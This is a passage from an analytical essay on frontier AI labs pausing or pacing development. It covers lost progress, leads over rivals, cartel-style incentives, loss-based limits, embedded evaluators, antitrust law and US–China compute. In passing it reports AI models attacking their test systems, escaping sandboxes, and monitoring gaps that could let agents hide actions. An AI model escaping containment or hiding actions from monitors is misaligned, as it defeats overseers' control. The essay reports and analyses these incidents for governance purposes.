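Six weeks is 1.38 months, which gives 2^0.38 − 1, or about 30%. The table also uses the slower trend from METR's original data, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

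| Delay | Length | Growth forgone, doubling in 3.6 months | Growth forgone, doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training pause in September | 11 days | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI, reinforcement-learning pause in August | 14 days | 9% | 5% |
| Anthropic, wait before using a new model to improve successors | 14 days | 9% | 5% |
| Anthropic, pretraining put back | 6 weeks | 30% | 15% |

The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's tasks. If all frontier progress had stopped for six weeks, that time horizon would be about 21 hours.

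Each percentage is an upper bound on the delay's effect, because no lab stopped all its work. While Anthropic waits to begin pretraining, its researchers can keep improving their methods and continue reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained. A run that starts in January may also use more chips and better data than one that started in November. These improvements would make up some of the six weeks before the model is finished. The trend also reflects every lab's work, so one lab's pause removes only part of it.

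The 14-day wait forgoes far less than 9% growth in the horizon, because Anthropic's researchers still have the previous model. If a new model made research 20% faster than the old one did (an invented figure), the company would do 14 days' worth of work during the wait instead of 16.8. It would lose less than three days of progress, or under 2% growth in the horizon. However, the loss recurs with each new frontier model, and it grows if each model helps research more than the last. That is plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's study of Anthropic as showing no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

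The time OpenAI lost to its August halt is harder to bound. The halt itself could have set work back by at most two weeks, but many workloads stayed suspended after it ended, so the total loss may be more than the 9% in the table.

The measure also has weaknesses. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. For one leading model, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. Models do less well on tasks where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A 30% change in the horizon therefore does not translate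 into a 30% change in what AI can do for a hospital or a school.

### How much of a lead a delay uses up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". His remark suggests that a leading lab acting alone can delay long enough to matter, but usually for no more than a few months before rivals catch up.

However a lab divides its pauses, it can't delay public access by more than the lead it started with, unless it gets further ahead between them. If a lab is three months (13 weeks) ahead and stops all progress for six weeks while its rival keeps going, the public waits six weeks longer and the lead shrinks to seven weeks. A second six-week stop delays the public by another six weeks and leaves a lead of one week. A third delays the public by only one week, and the lab ends up five weeks behind its rival. In total, the lab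 has stopped for 18 weeks and delayed access by 13.

The estimate of "rarely more than a few months" is also closer to a maximum than an average. If Anthropic's lead in November was three weeks, a true six-week standstill would delay public access by only three weeks. If OpenAI or Google was already ahead, it would cause no delay. The labs keep their best models private for a time, so none of them can be sure whether it is ahead.

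The passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single American lab could not use that larger lead to delay a release, because its American rivals would release long before the lead ran out. The lead would set the limit on delay only if all the American labs waited.

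Two evenly matched labs delay public access more if they pause at the same time than if they pause separately. OpenAI lost two weeks in August and eleven days in September, and Anthropic has put off pretraining for at least six weeks over the winter. If the two labs had been level, each pause would have given the other lab a small lead without delaying public access much. Simultaneous pauses of the same length would have delayed access until the next lab caught up.

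### What waiting costs and what it brings

Delaying a model costs a lab the extra sales the model would have made, not its existing sales. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 20% (another invented figure), a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.55 billion in sales. That is nearly as much as its adjusted operating profit for the first half of the year, though it would also save the cost of serving the extra demand. Some buyers may also move to a rival during the delay and stay there once they have adapted their software to its model.

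However, a lab that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve customers instead. When demand exceeds capacity, as it did at OpenAI in September, customers are already waiting. A lab that is short of chips therefore loses the least by postponing a training run, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge its motives for doing so.

Safety measures that stay in place use resources every day. OpenAI now monitors what its most capable models do in training and testing whenever they use tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) of the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, it can do about 83% as much of that work. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, and at that rate two months of growth offsets a 20% overhead. Permanent monitoring therefore sets the lab back about as much as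 a single two-month delay, and less if it covers only part of the lab's work.

Investors may push a lab to release sooner while its staff push it to wait. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and those shareholders can see what a late product costs them. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI became more cautious after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. A lab that depends on a few hundred people whom any rival would hire can lose more by alarming them than by launching late.

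Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety will have a cost but is worth it to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly. Confidence is harder to measure than the number and severity of incidents, and there OpenAI has some evidence that its weeks of work helped. In July it took a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack. In September its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The September escape was also much less serious, so the comparison is imperfect.

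Tests of the models support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave two models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, and a model that behaves well in the situation its developers had in mind may still fail in another. The September escape happened several weeks after the new controls began. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that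 the groups had not verified the fixes.

### What the labs have promised if a rival goes first

Labs account for this problem in their safety frameworks, where they commit to safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework has also linked the company's adoption of safeguards to whether other developers adopt similar ones.

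In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race on. Under the replacement policy, Anthropic would delay mainly when it believes it is leading and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

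All these clauses rest on the reasoning behind min(d, L), that withholding a dangerous capability protects hardly anyone once a rival has released it. They differ in how far they let a lab relax its safeguards after that. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival. If safeguards were scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a rival at 7, OpenAI could relax to 8 but no further. If the rival had promised to remain more protective than OpenAI, it could not relax at all. If it had made no such promise and released at 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. The condition therefore keeps two labs that both adopt it from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but a lab that hasn't adopted it can still set a low floor for the others.

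Clauses that commit a lab to wait only while it is ahead also weaken a promise that might have kept rivals careful, and so give them less reason to be patient. If the lab had credibly promised to hold its model back whatever others did, rivals would at least know that cutting corners would not provoke a faster race.

### Whether rivals follow

Even a delay shorter than L could have a lasting effect if other labs copied it. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works largely through hiring. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt. Once one company has tried a practice, a government can more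 easily require it of the rest.

Amodei's mechanism, in which competitors copy a leading lab's example, is plausible and probably works much as he describes for practices that take little money or time. A pause is different because a competitor that copies it loses sales and time, while one that doesn't can gain. Amodei also admits that a leading company has more influence over others but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Delay worsens this tension for the lab that delays, because each week of waiting reduces the lead that gives it influence.

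In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly reacting to their own accidents rather than imitating each other. Anthropic did not match the pause OpenAI announced in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cyber evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had escaped test environments that outside partners had misconfigured. According to Qianlong, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

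Restricted release of hacking tools looks more like a shared practice, but OpenAI does not seem to have simply copied Anthropic. It began offering vetted organisations special access to its cyber models in February, two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos. Both labs faced the same danger and had the same customers, so they could have reached the same decision independently.

Anthropic's pretraining delay came three months after OpenAI's first pause. Anthropic might have been responding to OpenAI's example, warnings from its own staff, or its finding that AI was speeding up its research. A day earlier, Google DeepMind's chief had credited the same effect for Gemini's rapid improvement.

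It would be better evidence of imitation if a rival adopted a measure too specific to be a coincidence. The 14-day wait is a good candidate because many labs might independently decide to improve their security, but few would independently bar a new model from improving its successors for a fixed period. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopts a similar wait in 2027, and its staff or recruits can say that Anthropic's example prompted it, then a measure that set Anthropic back by perhaps three days of progress will have slowed more than one lab.

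## What the leading labs can agree to delay together

A lab, or a group of labs acting together, can delay public access to a capability only until the strongest lab outside the group releases it. Suppose the second lab is one month behind the leader, the third is two months behind, and the best lab outside these three is seven months behind (about the average lag of Chinese models on Epoch AI's index since 2023). The leader can delay a capability by one month alone, or by two if the second lab also waits. If the third lab joins them, they can delay it by seven. The third lab can therefore ask for a lot in return for joining, even though it is the weakest of the three, because its participation adds five months.

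The group can also use this time by slowing down instead of stopping. If its members work at half speed while the outsider continues at full speed, the outsider catches up after 14 months. Either way the group gives up seven months of progress, but at half speed its safety researchers get newer models to study.

### How soon the others must notice cheating

Each lab in such a group would earn more if it deployed while the others waited. Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice month after month and can respond to the others' earlier choices.

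In any month, a lab earns C if all the labs pace themselves, N if they all race, and D if it secretly races while the others pace. D is the largest of the three and N the smallest. The other labs discover the cheating after T months, and from then on everyone races. A dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, where δ is a little below 1. In today's money:

value of pacing forever = C / (1 − δ)

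value of cheating = [D(1 − δ^T) + Nδ^T] / (1 − δ)

The first is at least as large as the second when

δ^T ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

A lab that cheats gains an extra D − C each month until the others find out, and its monthly income then falls by D − N. In an example with invented payoffs, D = 10, C = 6 and N = 4, with δ = 0.95. The right-hand side is then 4/6, or about 0.667. Since 0.95⁷ is about 0.698 and 0.95⁸ is about 0.663, the agreement holds only if the other labs discover the cheating within seven months.

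A δ of 0.95 a month means that a profit a year from now is worth only 54% of the same profit today. That discount would be very steep for a stable business such as a water company, but δ also covers the chance that the contest ends before the next payment arrives. The labs therefore have to detect cheating faster as the prize gets closer. If they expect recursive self-improvement to settle the race soon and δ falls to 0.9, they have to detect it within three months. If secret racing would pay 30 a month instead of 10, they have one month.

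Fear of a disaster has the opposite effect. If it lowers N from 4 to 2, the labs have 13 months. But racing to punish a lab that cheats is then more dangerous for the labs that kept their word, so the cheating lab may not believe they would do it.

The number of labs also matters. Suppose the labs together earn a profit of 24 a month when they all pace and 16 when they all race, split equally, and a lab that races secretly takes two-ninths of each rival's profit. With four labs, these assumptions give the payoffs above.

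| Labs in the agreement | C | D | N | Time to discover cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14.7 | 8 | 17 months |
| 3 | 8 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 10 months |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 months |
| 8 | 3 | 7.7 | 2 | 3 months |

A lab in a small group already has a large market share to protect and few rivals to take customers from, so it has less to gain by breaking an agreement to delay. But a small group helps only if it still includes every lab near the frontier. Four labs could make their agreement easier to keep by dropping the weakest member, but that lab would then be the strongest outsider and might be only weeks behind.

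### The proposals of 2026

Calls for a joint pause are not new. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it and no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

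*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement made that July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, among them Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. It says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It does not promise that the tools will be used, and Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

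Amodei went further in September. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Within 6 to 12 months, he fears, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

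1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

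Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The second step could hardly provide that much time, because he accepts that companies in democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over Chinese models, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A two-year delay would require the third and hardest step.

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them named a speed, a starting date or a penalty, so a lab that intended to race could have posted the same words. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI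 and Anthropic to start pacing without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, he would consider the proposal an attempt at regulatory capture.

### A limit based on predicting text

In November OpenAI proposed something that labs could measure. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over a test text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave a probability of 0.5 to the correct token and 0.5 to one other would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

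Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a vast body of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of his published figures. On internal code OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

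He would base the common limits on perplexity and other measurements. One milestone he suggests for crossing the first limit is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30 and added that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

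Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, labs can easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

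A limit on loss can miss gains in capability. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The frontier on Epoch AI's version of the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so if the two scales are similar, a limit on loss would have missed roughly a year of progress.

Comparing labs is also difficult. Each measures loss on its own private code, and they split text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with values of −ln(p) that add up to 90 for each. If one lab's software splits the page into 100 tokens and the other's into 125, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing these losses directly would make Anthropic's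 models appear too close to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of letters instead would remove this difference, but the labs would still have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

A fixed limit would also hurt the leader most, because followers could keep improving until they reached it and erased the leader's advantage. A limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei's second step allows for, would keep the labs in roughly the same order and might be easier for the leader to accept. It would be harder to check, because an evaluator would have to measure the difference between two models instead of comparing one model with a fixed limit.

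### Evaluators inside the labs

A lab can hide a training run from its rivals for months, but an evaluator who works inside the lab and can see the loss curve might notice it within days. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment.

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its findings without the company's approval. Anthropic keeps the right to require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny reported that METR took no payment for its earlier eleven-week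 study at Anthropic, although the company supplied free tokens.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's task as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a shorter review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

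| Lab | Evaluator | Length | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (six people) | ongoing | employee-like | no veto, narrow redactions |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research (six people) | four months | limited to agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | redactions, requests for delay |
| OpenAI | Transluce | six weeks | internal alignment tests | redactions, requests for delay |

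Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise. He notes that OpenAI now measures itself against the White House accord, a looser pledge by several companies to work with outside assessors. By early December, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, and other evaluators would be wise to insist on the same right.

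METR's study of Anthropic shows what a reviewer with inside access can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was not false, but a rival deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain would want to know that the estimate was nearly two.

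The study ran from August 12 to October 29, and METR published it on November 5. A breach on the first day would have become public within three months, which is fast enough for the hypothetical four-lab agreement. A breach the week after the evaluators left might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so permanent access is worth more than occasional studies, even thorough ones.

Redaction makes it harder for labs to check that they are all keeping to an agreed pace. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly, but a rival would need to see this information. A simple arrangement would let the evaluators withhold every figure and publish only whether the lab had crossed an agreed limit. None of the terms so far includes this, since there is no common limit to check.

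Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a lab. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

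Both criticisms are fair if the evaluators have to make a lab comply. In the repeated game they only have to report, and rivals impose the penalty by ending their own delays. The rivals still have to trust the evaluators, so Gyges's point about social ties matters more here than Karpf's about penalties. Anthropic could end METR's access, but its rivals would notice at once and might well treat that as an admission that it had broken the agreement.

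### What antitrust law allows

Even a pacing agreement that every lab wanted to keep might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output are the standard example, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement between competitors not to develop or release products.

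Safety may not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other for work, arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an assault on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Defendants may argue that their agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. The labs' position is quite close to the second argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who bought nothing from them. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

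The labs' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. If two labs share their tests for whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, neither sells any less, and both avoid duplicated work. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and probably approve. The exchange becomes riskier if it includes launch dates or the scores of unreleased models, because competitors can use such facts to coordinate. Pachocki acknowledged that his perplexity figures give rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, although he published them rather than sharing them privately with competitors.

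A common safety standard, such as an agreement that no lab will run agents without monitoring their use of tools, falls in the middle. Many industries set standards of this kind, and the labs could argue that customers benefit from products they can trust and compare. Their case is stronger if each lab decides for itself how and when to comply. OpenAI's proposed limit is harder to classify. The labs would call it a standard, but until they reached the milestone, none of them could sell a model with better pretraining, even if customers wanted one. A court could easily see that as a restriction on output.

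An agreement to fix a release date is the riskiest kind. If three labs promise each other not to release their next models before July 1, they have agreed to withhold products from customers, and a court may not consider their reasons. The same date would be lawful if Congress set it, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Companies may lobby together for a rule they could not lawfully agree to among themselves, so the July statement carries little risk.

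The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the lab pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, since there is no agreement, and high if the labs sign a contract with one another. A middle option is for each lab to contract separately with a shared auditor. Felstead finds this more defensible, though one lab's failed test would still stop another's work.

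In a repeated game, labs cooperate best when they commit clearly, watch each other and punish breaches. But anyone suing them would point to these same practices as proof of an agreement.

### The September lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They claim that the companies agreed in public, mostly on September 12, to slow down together, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption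 from antitrust law.

By early December 2026 there was no news of a ruling. The plaintiffs will first have to prove an agreement, which is difficult because competitors can say similar things, and even act alike, without one. A post saying that the details need working through is weak evidence that anyone had settled them. The plaintiffs will also have to show harm. The labs' pauses that autumn may have delayed a few products by weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic each gave their own reasons for pausing. A subscriber who could switch to a rival's equally good model also lost little.

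The suit may influence the labs even if it fails. Each new meeting on pacing could produce documents for the plaintiffs, and a cautious lawyer would advise a lab against sending anyone. Altman seemed less worried, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety.

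### An exemption, or a cover for collusion

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of antitrust law discourages even harmless cooperation. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbours for work on safety, modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Even without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

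Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance of this kind to an exemption, though at least one would accept a formal exemption. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. One contributor thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with the safety concerns under existing law, and another wanted direct regulation of AI instead. A third objected to any approach that weighs safety against lost competition, because the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it and because, if safety can excuse a restraint, companies will propose other social goals as excuses.

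Guidance would be quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw, but it would protect the labs less. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company what it intends to do. The letter does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Only Congress could give that protection, and Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to it.

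Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Economics gives them some support. In the earlier invented market with room for four labs, each lab earns $4 billion a year before training costs if they compete, and $6.25 billion if they jointly cut their output to a monopolist's level. Agreeing to slow progress could also save them money on training, because much of that spending only keeps them level with each other. Profit alone could therefore make C larger than N, and a lab's willingness to sign would reveal little about its motives.

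The terms of an agreement would show more clearly whether the labs are mainly worried about safety or are acting as a cartel. Labs that are mainly worried about safety can leave prices and existing products alone, let someone outside the industry decide when the restriction begins and ends, and accept an expiry date. A cartel would dislike all of these conditions, especially the last. Felstead wants clearer protection for cooperation on safety but opposes a general exemption and would attach conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. A waiver that covered only capability limits checked by outside evaluators would give the labs most of what they say they need.

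### What the labs have signed

The labs' formal commitments so far are with their evaluators. OpenAI has signed agreements with its four evaluation groups, and Anthropic has accepted terms under which it cannot veto METR's reports. No lab has made a binding promise to another lab to limit its training, delay a release, or stop when a rival stops. Nor have the labs agreed on a first limit, a common test, or a penalty. Anthropic said earlier in the year that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but this was a prediction of its own behavior that no rival could enforce.

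METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the shared auditor in Felstead's middle option partly exists already. A binding contract may also be unnecessary, since in the repeated game each lab needs only to see what the others do and expect them to respond. Each lab could announce its own limit, let METR report whether it complied, and remain free to drop the limit if a rival exceeded its own. This looks much safer under antitrust law than a contract, provided each lab really decides alone. The September lawsuit may test that condition, because the plaintiffs treat public statements by four competitors as an agreement.

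## Limits set by outside rivals, suppliers and governments

Even if every leading lab agreed to wait, others could change when people get to use a model. A developer outside the agreement could release first, which would break the argument's fifth premise, that nobody outside can undo the delay. A chip shortage could keep most people from using a model that is officially on sale. A government could block a release or require a later one.

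### What the lead over China is worth

Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that beyond that point, Chinese projects that nobody is pacing "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". David Sacks and other technology figures objected that any slowdown helps adversaries who don't share these safety concerns to catch up. Both sides expect a slowdown to shrink the lead, but they disagree about how much the lost months matter. Amodei is willing to give up some of the lead for safety as long as some remains. Sacks's objection counts against a six-week slowdown only if a lead of seven months is noticeably more valuable than one of five and a half.

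In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a small lead decides much. He asks which capabilities the lead covers, how long it lasts, and why models should matter more than factories, energy, engineers and alliances. He is questioning Amodei, but his questions weaken Sacks's objection at least as much, because it relies on even smaller differences.

A Chinese lab ends the public's wait only if it releases the capability that American labs are holding back. If the Chinese government keeps the capability for its military or intelligence services, the public still has to wait, and the danger that worries Amodei and Sacks grows. The min(d, L) rule applies only to a release, while most of the argument about China is about this military and intelligence use.

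Beijing has shown little interest in slowing down on the terms of Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. It called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn about the other's accidents, but it would not require either to slow down.

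### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies to objections like Sacks's. It takes pacing to mean running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, and argues that this would do the United States little harm. Haste has already set OpenAI back by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal it, and a slower pace would give labs time to protect their weights. They seem to need that time, since Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

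Parrack's main argument is about computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American lab could do research about 1.9 times as fast, given equally good models. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the American lab could match its rival's speed with 29% of its compute. If it instead used twice as much compute as its rival, it would work 1.4 times as fast and have 43% of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

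The record since 2023 does not fit this well. If American labs had really been working 1.9 times as fast, their lead would have grown by nearly a month every month. Instead, Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average. Compute may have mattered less for research so far than Parrack expects it to as AI does more of the work. Or Chinese labs may have made up the difference by copying. If they did, the leader would lose less of its lead by slowing down than it seems, because a follower that depends on copying would have less to copy.

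Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute. If China put all of its compute into one project while the American total stayed split evenly among four labs, each American lab would have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project and, under the square-root rule, would work 1.5 times as fast. That advantage is smaller than the national totals suggest.

Parrack's case is stronger for deployment than for research. If the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times as much as China. If four American labs each ran a research programme of that size, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. Even if its models were no better than China's, the United States could run many more copies of them.

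### Why more compute is not the same as a longer lead

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Horinger, a data centre in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

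Horinger is held back by its chips rather than by energy. China has plenty of electricity, but American export controls have left Huawei with slower and less efficient chips. Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. With about 30% of the power and 7% of the computing, Horinger would be getting roughly a quarter as much computing from each megawatt.

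Two sites cannot represent the United States and China as a whole, and the size of the gap between the countries depends on what is counted. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work, at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the output of the two countries' main chip designers.

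| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
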